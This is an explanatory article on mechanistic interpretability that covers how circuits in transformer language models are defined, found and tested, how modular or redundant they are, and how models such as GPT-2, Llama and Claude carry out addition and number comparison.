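# How modular or redundant the circuits behind reasoning in large language models are

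## What do circuit, modular and redundant mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To continue "86 + 15 =" correctly, or to name the capital of the country where the Rhine rises, the network has to combine pieces of information rather than just recall a phrase. Current models can often do this without writing out any steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how by tracing which parts of the network perform a given task, and they call such a set of parts a circuit.

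Once circuits for several tasks have been found, one can ask how they are arranged in a single network. The circuits are modular if tasks such as addition and logic run on separate parts rather than the same ones. They are redundant if several sets of parts can each do the same task alone, rather than one set doing all of it. Both terms come from engineering and biology, and they need some care in a network where every part connects directly to every later part.

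### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put this vector, the residual stream, at the centre of their account of the architecture, and most later work on circuits follows them. The stream starts out as a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer then adds two things to it:

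$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The attention block computes its output from $h$, and the MLP block computes its output from the sum of $h$ and the attention block's output. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the sum of all attention and MLP outputs so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the full equation, leaving out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly folds into the neighbouring weights. What layer 3 adds is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and heads do this, as a kind of clean-up. A part in layer 30 can also read layer 3's contribution directly, without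 help from layers 4 to 29. Multiplying the matrix through which the early part writes by the matrix through which the late part reads gives the strength of the direct connection between them, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight.

An attention block contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs together. Each head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's stream. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the same stream without interfering with each other's contributions.

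An MLP block moves nothing between positions. It transforms each position's vector separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and its outputs are the block's neurons. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and all their outputs have to pass through the stream.

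That crowding is one reason why single neurons are hard to interpret. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers often work instead with features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent something describable and may span many neurons. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network represented more than two. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours,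 but rare features are seldom active together and the nonlinearity filters out small errors.

These were toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, two tasks can use the same neurons but depend on different features, so whether they "share parts" depends on whether we count neurons or features as the parts.

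### What counts as a circuit

Because each part of a transformer adds its output to what earlier parts produced, the model can be treated as a graph. The nodes are the parts, and an edge runs from each part to every later part that can receive its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 parts. The edge counts and densities in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) imply about 32,500 candidate connections between them.

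A circuit is a small piece of this graph that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subset of parts or connections that, when preserved, recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance under a stated intervention and scoring method. The intervention is usually some form of ablation, which means switching parts off. The experimenter has to decide how sparse the subset must be and how much performance counts as substantial. The definition also doesn't require a circuit to be unique. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

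The experimenter also chooses how finely to divide the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran the same analysis on whole heads and MLP blocks and then on single MLP neurons. Their models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A claim that two tasks "use different parts" therefore means something quite different at each level.

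### Modular, entangled, redundant

Here, a network is modular when different functions rely on largely separate parts. Attention heads and MLP blocks are separate in the architecture, but they don't necessarily have separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks out of distinct modules and found that the division did not in general make the modules specialise.

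Two functions are entangled when they share parts, so that changing one changes the other. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) counts shared representations, processing pathways and parameters as entanglement. Modularity and entanglement come in degrees, and a network can be modular for one pair of tasks and entangled for another.

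A network is redundant when a function survives the loss of a part because other parts do, or can do, the same work. It is tempting to treat this as the opposite of modular, on the picture that a modular system is tidy and a redundant one is a tangle. But the two properties are independent. Take an invented network with four parts, A to D, and two tasks, addition and logic:

| Arrangement | Addition needs | Logic needs | Without A | Without A and B |
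|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, not redundant | A and B | C and D | addition fails | addition fails |
| Modular and redundant | A or B | C or D | both work | addition fails |
| Redundant, not modular | any one of the four | any one of the four | both work | both work |
| Neither | all four | all four | both fail | both fail |

The "neither" arrangement is entanglement at its purest, since nobody could break addition there and leave logic standing.

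If an experimenter removes only A, nothing fails in either redundant arrangement, so removing one part at a time can't show whether the tasks share parts. Removing A and B together does distinguish the two arrangements, but even GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of heads and MLP blocks, and removing pairs may not be enough.

Small real networks can also have separate modules that duplicate each other. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, split modularity into two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses if it applies the same weights each time a function recurs. To test reuse, they trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. One adder could have served both pairs, but the networks learned two, in almost entirely different weights. When the researchers deleted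 the weights that the first pair needed from a recurrent network (one that processes its input over several time steps), accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 100%.

### Four things that go by the name of redundancy

The second adder did not help add the first pair of numbers, so it is redundant only in a loose sense. People use "redundant" for at least four different situations.

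In **parallel routes**, several parts of the model work on the same answer at once in every normal run. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in a language model that computes the sum modulo 2, 5, 10 and so on at the same time. For 6 + 8, it gets 0, 4 and 4. These results overlap, because the remainder modulo 10 determines the other two, and the remainders modulo 2 and 5 together determine the one modulo 10. In principle, the module could lose any one of the three and still have the same information, but later layers might not be able to use it.

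**Backups** are parts that do little until another part fails. In the standard example, GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Certain attention heads copy that name to the output. Other heads, largely inactive in normal runs, take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the main ones. Chen and colleagues rightly distinguish these backups from circuits that coexist in an undamaged model. A backup that activates only after damage is evidence of how the damaged model behaves, which may not be how the intact model reached its answer.

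**Information stored twice.** A transformer runs from the first layer to the last and cannot go back. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) considers what this means for questions such as "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" The model has to look up Bob's boss, then that person's best friend. By the time it has the first answer, it may already have passed the layers that held the table of relationships, so later layers appear to need a copy of the same facts. With 1,000 people and 10 kinds of relationship, one table takes about 100,000 bits and two copies take 200,000, which is still far less than the million or so bits needed to memorise every two-step answer. The early copy serves the first step and the late copy the second, so neither is a spare, and damage to either could break the chain.

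**Layers that add little.** Because the stream carries everything forward, a block that contributes nothing useful does no harm, and neither does removing it. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025), a three-layer toy transformer kept nearly the same accuracy when the researchers skipped all of its MLP blocks, because those blocks had been doing no work that other parts needed to take over.

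Only parallel routes and backups meet the definition of redundancy given above. A stored copy may not protect the model against losing the original, and an idle layer is merely surplus. An ablation that leaves performance intact is equally consistent with parallel routes, backups and idle layers, so intact performance alone is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

Biologists also distinguish redundancy from degeneracy, which the language-model literature mostly does not. *Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in complex systems, uses redundancy for identical parts with identical functions, and degeneracy for different parts whose functions overlap only under some conditions. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, on the immune system, gives the example of a boat with two engines, which is redundant, and a boat with sails and oars, which is degenerate. Nothing in ordinary training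 copies one attention head onto another, so parts with overlapping functions in language models should mostly be degenerate. Such parts may compensate for each other on some kinds of input but not others.

### Measuring overlap

To say how far two circuits share parts, researchers mostly use the Jaccard overlap, also known as intersection over union. It is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

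$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Whether an overlap of, say, 3% is small depends on how much overlap chance alone would give.

Suppose each circuit is a random selection that holds a fraction $p$ of all parts. A given part lies in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. The expected overlap is then about

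$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow et al., 2019) proves the general formula for the overlap expected by chance between sets of different sizes. Two circuits that each hold 10% of all parts would have a Jaccard similarity of 5.3% by chance, and two that each hold 0.1% would have 0.05%.

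Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, took the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks and found an average overlap of 3.0% between tasks from different domains, such as language and physical reasoning. This small overlap supports their case that the domains are largely separate, but it is also about sixty times the chance level, so the domains are not independent.

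The formula assumes that every part is equally likely to appear in a circuit, but real circuits use some parts more often than others. If two circuits each hold 10% of all parts but both draw only on the same half of the network, the overlap expected by chance is 11%. Overlap also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. In another experiment by Csordás and colleagues, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the Jaccard overlap could not have passed 26% even if multiplication had used every addition weight.

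### What hangs on the answer

Modularity matters most directly for whether anyone can change one ability without affecting the rest. Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, varying how entangled biology knowledge was with everything else, then applied three standard methods for making a model forget biology. With two of the methods, the least entangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage elsewhere as the most entangled one, for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the difference was only 1.3-fold and the error bars overlapped. The researchers acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed more than entanglement, but the least entangled models suffered less damage with all three methods.

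Modularity also matters for compression. If a model has separate modules for different purposes, someone who needs it for only one purpose could delete the rest. *EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks called experts. Training pushed all the tokens of a document towards a shared pool of experts, and the finished model stayed effective on a task when only a small fraction of its experts were kept. But the training method was designed to produce this modularity, and the parts of an ordinary model may not be so easy to separate.

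Redundancy also affects how much we can trust a circuit as an explanation. The claim that a model reached its answer through a particular circuit is much weaker if other circuits in the same model could also have produced that answer. Chen and colleagues hold that a circuit found by current methods is one valid account among many. If they are right, switching off "the" circuit for a dangerous ability might not remove the ability.

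## How do researchers find a circuit?

Researchers find circuits by changing something inside a network and measuring the effect on its output. They developed many of their methods on one small task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure for this task is to list the names so far, cross out the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

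Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. If disabling a head lowers the difference, that head was probably helping.

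### Switching parts off

The crudest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. But later parts of the model may depend on the head's typical output, so zeroing it can disrupt much more than the task being studied. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts had the same sentence patterns but three different names. In the original sentences one name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved that information.

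Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue for this method in *MIB* on the grounds that each part then takes only values it would produce on some input.

Activation patching generalises this and needs three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every activation, then does the same with a corrupted prompt, such as one with three different names. In the third run, the experimenter uses one of the two prompts but replaces one part's activation with the stored activation from the other, and the model recomputes everything downstream. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity, which is whether the model can still answer without that part's clean activation. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, which is whether that part alone restores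 the answer.

The choice of corrupted prompt can greatly change which heads appear necessary. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by the necessity test. The four induction heads described below all ranked in the top 26 with three-name prompts, but none did with prompts that only swapped the two names. This is presumably because the swapped prompt also repeats a name, so the heads that signal repetition behave much the same on it as on the original.

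### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, for example straight to the final scores and not through other heads. Three heads in the late layers stood out, and on average they gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence where those three attend, then for the heads that feed *those*, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

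| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
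| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. Even this hand-made map has some redundancy, since two groups of heads detect the repeated name and most groups have several that do similar work. It also doesn't explain the MLP blocks.

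### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts from the full graph and works back from the output, one edge at a time. It patches each edge with its corrupted value and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand. But it needs a forward pass for every edge, and the number of edges grows quickly with model size.

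Attribution patching replaces those experiments with an estimate. If $m$ is the logit difference and $h$ is a part's activation, then

$$\text{score} = (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

The first factor is how far patching would move the activation, and the gradient is how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in that activation. Their product gives the exact effect of patching if the output changes linearly with the activation. Barez and colleagues report that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model at once.

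Networks are not straight lines, so the gradient at the clean prompt may say little about what happens further away. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied integrated gradients to the problem. This version takes the gradient at several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and uses their average:

$$\text{score} = (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\bigg|_{x_i}$$

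Here $x_i$ lies a fraction $i/n$ of the way along. Five steps worked better than two.

Researchers can find a circuit by learning a mask over the model's edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the clean signal gets through. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping few edges. Rounding the numbers to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. In CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, this method found circuits that matched the full model's performance on the task with 0.04% of its edges.

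### Tracing features instead of heads

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and single neurons are often polysemantic. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that works with features instead. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the MLP blocks' outputs from a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives what they call a replacement model.

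The transcoder is an imperfect substitute, so for each prompt researchers add error terms that supply what it failed to reproduce, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, and each feature affects later features linearly, so its influence is easy to compute. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these influences, from the words of the prompt through the active features to the output.

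The error terms are computation that the graph leaves unexplained. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attends where it does. Much of the indirect object circuit depends on this, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

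### How redundancy misleads these methods

Suppose an output equals min(1, A + B), where A and B are the activations of two parts, and both are 1. Removing either part alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Attribution patching also fails here. When A + B = 2, the output is flat, so both gradients are zero and each part scores 1 × 0 = 0.

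Integrated gradients do better. Raise A and B together from 0 to 1. The output climbs until both reach 0.5 and then stays at 1. The gradient for each part is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each gets a credit of 0.5, and the two credits add up to the whole output. (With only five steps, two of the five gradients are 1 and the credit comes out as 0.4.)

But a credit of 0.5 does not reveal that the parts are redundant. Compare two other outputs, one to which each part contributes half and one that needs both parts:

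| Output | Effect of removing one part | Effect of restoring one part | Gradient score | Integrated gradients | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, A + B): either is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (A + B)/2: each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| max(0, A + B − 1): both needed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients give 0.5 in every row. The rows differ in how the effect of removing a part compares with the effect of restoring it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three arrangements OR, ADDER and AND gates, and recommend running every method in both directions to tell them apart. In the usual direction, ACDC drops whichever OR input it tests first and keeps the other. A learned mask also keeps one input, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. This is one reason repeated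 runs can return different circuits. On GPT-2 small, removing a circuit found in both directions did more damage than removing one of the same size found only in the usual direction. In the indirect object circuit, inputs to the same OR gate almost always had the same function, while inputs to the same AND gate usually had different functions.

GPT-2 small behaves much like the first row. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues restore head 9.9, a main name mover, in a corrupted run, it adds 2.575 to the logit difference. Removing it from a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, and its rank falls from first to twelfth. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found that removal tests even ranked the backup heads above the main name movers, 0.74 to 0.14. When the team also held other heads at their normal values so they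 could not compensate, the main name movers ranked higher, 1.16 to 0.60.

Methods that work on artificial models may still fail when one part's effect depends on the state of the others. ACDC and Edge Pruning both recovered known circuits in small transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs. But *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examined 129 such programs and found no such dependence in 99 of them. A method can score perfectly on those 99 without having to solve the min(1, A + B) problem.

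### Testing a finished circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. The first is faithfulness, which means that the circuit behaves like the full model when everything else is ablated. Their circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, which suggests that faithfulness can't be the only test.

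The second test, completeness, targets redundancy directly. If the circuit contains everything relevant, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage to both. Removing random heads or whole groups of heads produced only small gaps between the two. But a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, which showed that the circuit was missing something. The third test, minimality, checks whether every head makes a difference once some other set of heads is removed. Every head did, though some by only about 1% of the logit difference.

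*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced these searches with statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The tests check whether a circuit performs as well as the model, whether removing it eliminates all information about the task, and whether it has any unnecessary edges. Two circuits compiled from programs passed. Of the four that researchers had found in trained models, the one for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) passed two tests and one for completing code documentation passed one. The indirect object circuit and one for comparing years failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit and 50% in the year-comparison circuit could be removed without making them less faithful. Still, both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

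Removing the indirect object circuit hurt performance more than removing the entire model, which looked paradoxical at the time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found the same effect when patching attention heads and explained it. Patching the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads contribute 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but once it is patched they shift the logits towards the wrong name by 1.08. The damage from removing a circuit therefore depends partly on what the rest of the model does in its absence, so that damage alone is a poor measure of how necessary the circuit is.

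In many studies, researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected heads, rather than only the edges that the method chose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this inflates a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a stricter method, neural network verification, which proves properties over whole ranges of inputs instead of sampling prompts.

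### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in *MIB*, runs different methods on the same models and tasks. It rescales faithfulness so that 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the intact one. It then measures circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of its two scores is the average distance from 1 across these sizes, so lower is better:

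| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark. The learned mask comes from a method called uniform gradient sampling. The comparison did not include ACDC or Edge Pruning. The methods in the table are practically tied on GPT-2 small, the model on which researchers developed them.

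Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the gradient methods only try to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also suggest that it can't predict the effect of removing many edges at once because it tests each edge alone, which is the min(1, A + B) problem again. Testing edges alone can't be the whole explanation, because the learned mask considers many edges together and did not come first either.

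*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that now leads the benchmark's public ranking, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns an ordering of all the parts, so that one training run yields good circuits of every size. The ranking uses the benchmark's other score, which is the average faithfulness across sizes, and treats higher as better, even though a circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does, which can happen if a method keeps the name movers and leaves out the heads that oppose them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the score.

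*Slaying the Hydra* shows how much results depend on the choice of method. Its own method, JuntaLearner, tests whole sets of attention heads to catch redundancy. The paper's benchmark covers twelve combinations of model and task. On the score that penalises overshooting, converted so that a perfect total is 12, JuntaLearner got 9.1 and Matryoshka attribution got 1.0.

I would not read that as a victory over redundancy, though.

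On a separate set of fifteen combinations, with one configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 for the damage its circuits did when removed and 0.59 for faithfulness. Exact patching of single heads scored 0.64 and 0.59. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97. A single score would hide another difference between methods. Matryoshka attribution, which trains on keeping a behaviour, was often better at keeping it, while JuntaLearner, which trains on destroying the behaviour, was usually better at that. These goals can favour different heads because, when the network has backups elsewhere, removing the heads that can produce an answer may not prevent it.

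## What do reasoning circuits look like?

Choosing between two names takes little reasoning. The best-mapped circuits for harder tasks add small numbers or apply stated rules. When a model adds numbers, a few attention heads bring the numbers together and the MLP blocks do most of the computing. Logic puzzles depend mainly on attention heads, perhaps because the answers are already in the prompt and the model only has to find them.

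### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied circuit tracing, a method they had developed, to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Their graph shows several routes running at the same time. On one route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates another for sums ending in 5. On a second route, features for the numbers' rough size activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to a sum near 92. A third route has intermediate precision. The full answer appears only in the last layers, where 95 gets the highest score because it ends in 5 and is closer to 92 than 85 or 105 is.

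The researchers call the feature for a pair of digits a lookup-table feature, because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. It can't skip this step. Before the nonlinearity, a feature's input is a sum of one term for each number, so any feature $f$ obeys

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If $f$ is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A clean "the sum is 5" feature therefore can't read the two numbers directly and needs an intermediate step that handles particular pairs.

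To check the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of chosen groups of features and observed the effects on the other features and the output. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 shut down the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for a final 9 gave 91, however, where the same logic predicts 92. Suppressing the size features did the reverse, disabling the size route and leaving the last-digit route mostly intact. Suppressing only the lookup-table feature spread the output over a range of about five numbers, which is roughly as precise as the remaining routes are on their own.

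These routes are modular, since either can fail without disabling the other. They run in parallel but are hardly redundant, because each supplies something the other lacks, and the model gets the sum wrong if it loses either.

The same lookup-table feature is also active in text without a written sum, such as a list of citations where the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9, but they also feed later features that multiply the 9 by 3. The model thus uses one adder for many tasks, whereas the small networks of Csordás and colleagues learned a second adder for a second pair of numbers.

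### Heuristics or a clock?

Two other groups studied how open models do addition, and their accounts seem to conflict. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLP blocks from layer 16 on produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later layers are enough to produce it.

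Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. No single neuron identifies the answer, 158, but their combined effects give it the highest score. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and named the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

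The researchers tested this by switching off all the neurons of one type. On prompts to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. So the model still got most answers right without an entire heuristic. One reason is that the neurons don't respond to every prompt they should, so removing them had little effect on some prompts. The other is a kind of redundancy. Several heuristics contribute to each answer, and those that remain often contribute enough to keep the correct answer ranked first. Accuracy fell much more when the researchers instead removed neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer in this way brought accuracy close to zero.

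The model also gets some sums wrong with these heuristics. Having too few matching heuristics doesn't explain the errors, because the wrongly answered prompts had slightly more matching neurons than the others. Those neurons added a little less to the right answer's score.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they fitted the residual stream at a number $a$ with

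$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a dial that goes round once every $T$ steps, and the first entry places it on a straight line. Together they trace a generalised helix with nine coordinates.

Adding numbers on a dial means adding their angles. On the ten-step dial, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the hundred-step dial, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342°, the position of 95. If the angles were exact, the hundred-step dial would be enough for any sum below 100. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the ten-step dial, so an error that makes the hundred-step dial ambiguous can leave the last digit clear on the ten-step dial.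 The dials carry overlapping information, as in the addition module that Goodfire described.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the full original activation. A fit with the same number of ordinary principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. In their account, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move both numbers' helices to the last token, the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. Patching only 20 of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all.

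They traced these steps only in GPT-J. For the other two models, they offer as evidence that the helix of the sum appears at the last token. The helix also did worse than the principal components on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, so the models' representations of numbers probably have some structure that the helix doesn't capture.

Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain why one found an algorithm and the other didn't. To a large extent, they describe the same thing at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark, who model the inputs of individual neurons with the same waves, treat it as a reading of the ten-step dial. But the Anthropic researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for sums that begin with a particular digit,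 and the dials don't describe these well. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism.

The split between size and remainder appears in all this work, but the components that handle each part differ between models. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition. They found that its MLP blocks mainly approximate the size of the answer, while its attention blocks mainly work out remainders, such as whether the sum is even. In GPT-J, the attention heads mostly pass the numbers along, and the MLP blocks compute both size and remainder.

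### Comparing two numbers

Even on a still simpler task, much can depend on the model. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models whether one four-digit number is greater than another. All six got at least 98% right. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching two heads in layer 24 one at a time restores 37% and 20% of the difference between right and wrong answers, and no other head restores more than 7%. These two heads have different roles, though both receive their signal from the same head in layer 20. One is the main input to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other is the main input to a neuron that promotes "No".

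The other Qwen models have a similar arrangement, but Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B don't seem to. In Qwen2.5-3B, true and false comparisons separate clearly only after the two heads have acted. In Llama3-8B, they already separate in layer 13, two layers before the strongest head, so that head must be passing on a signal from elsewhere. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the computation in Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B is spread over many heads.

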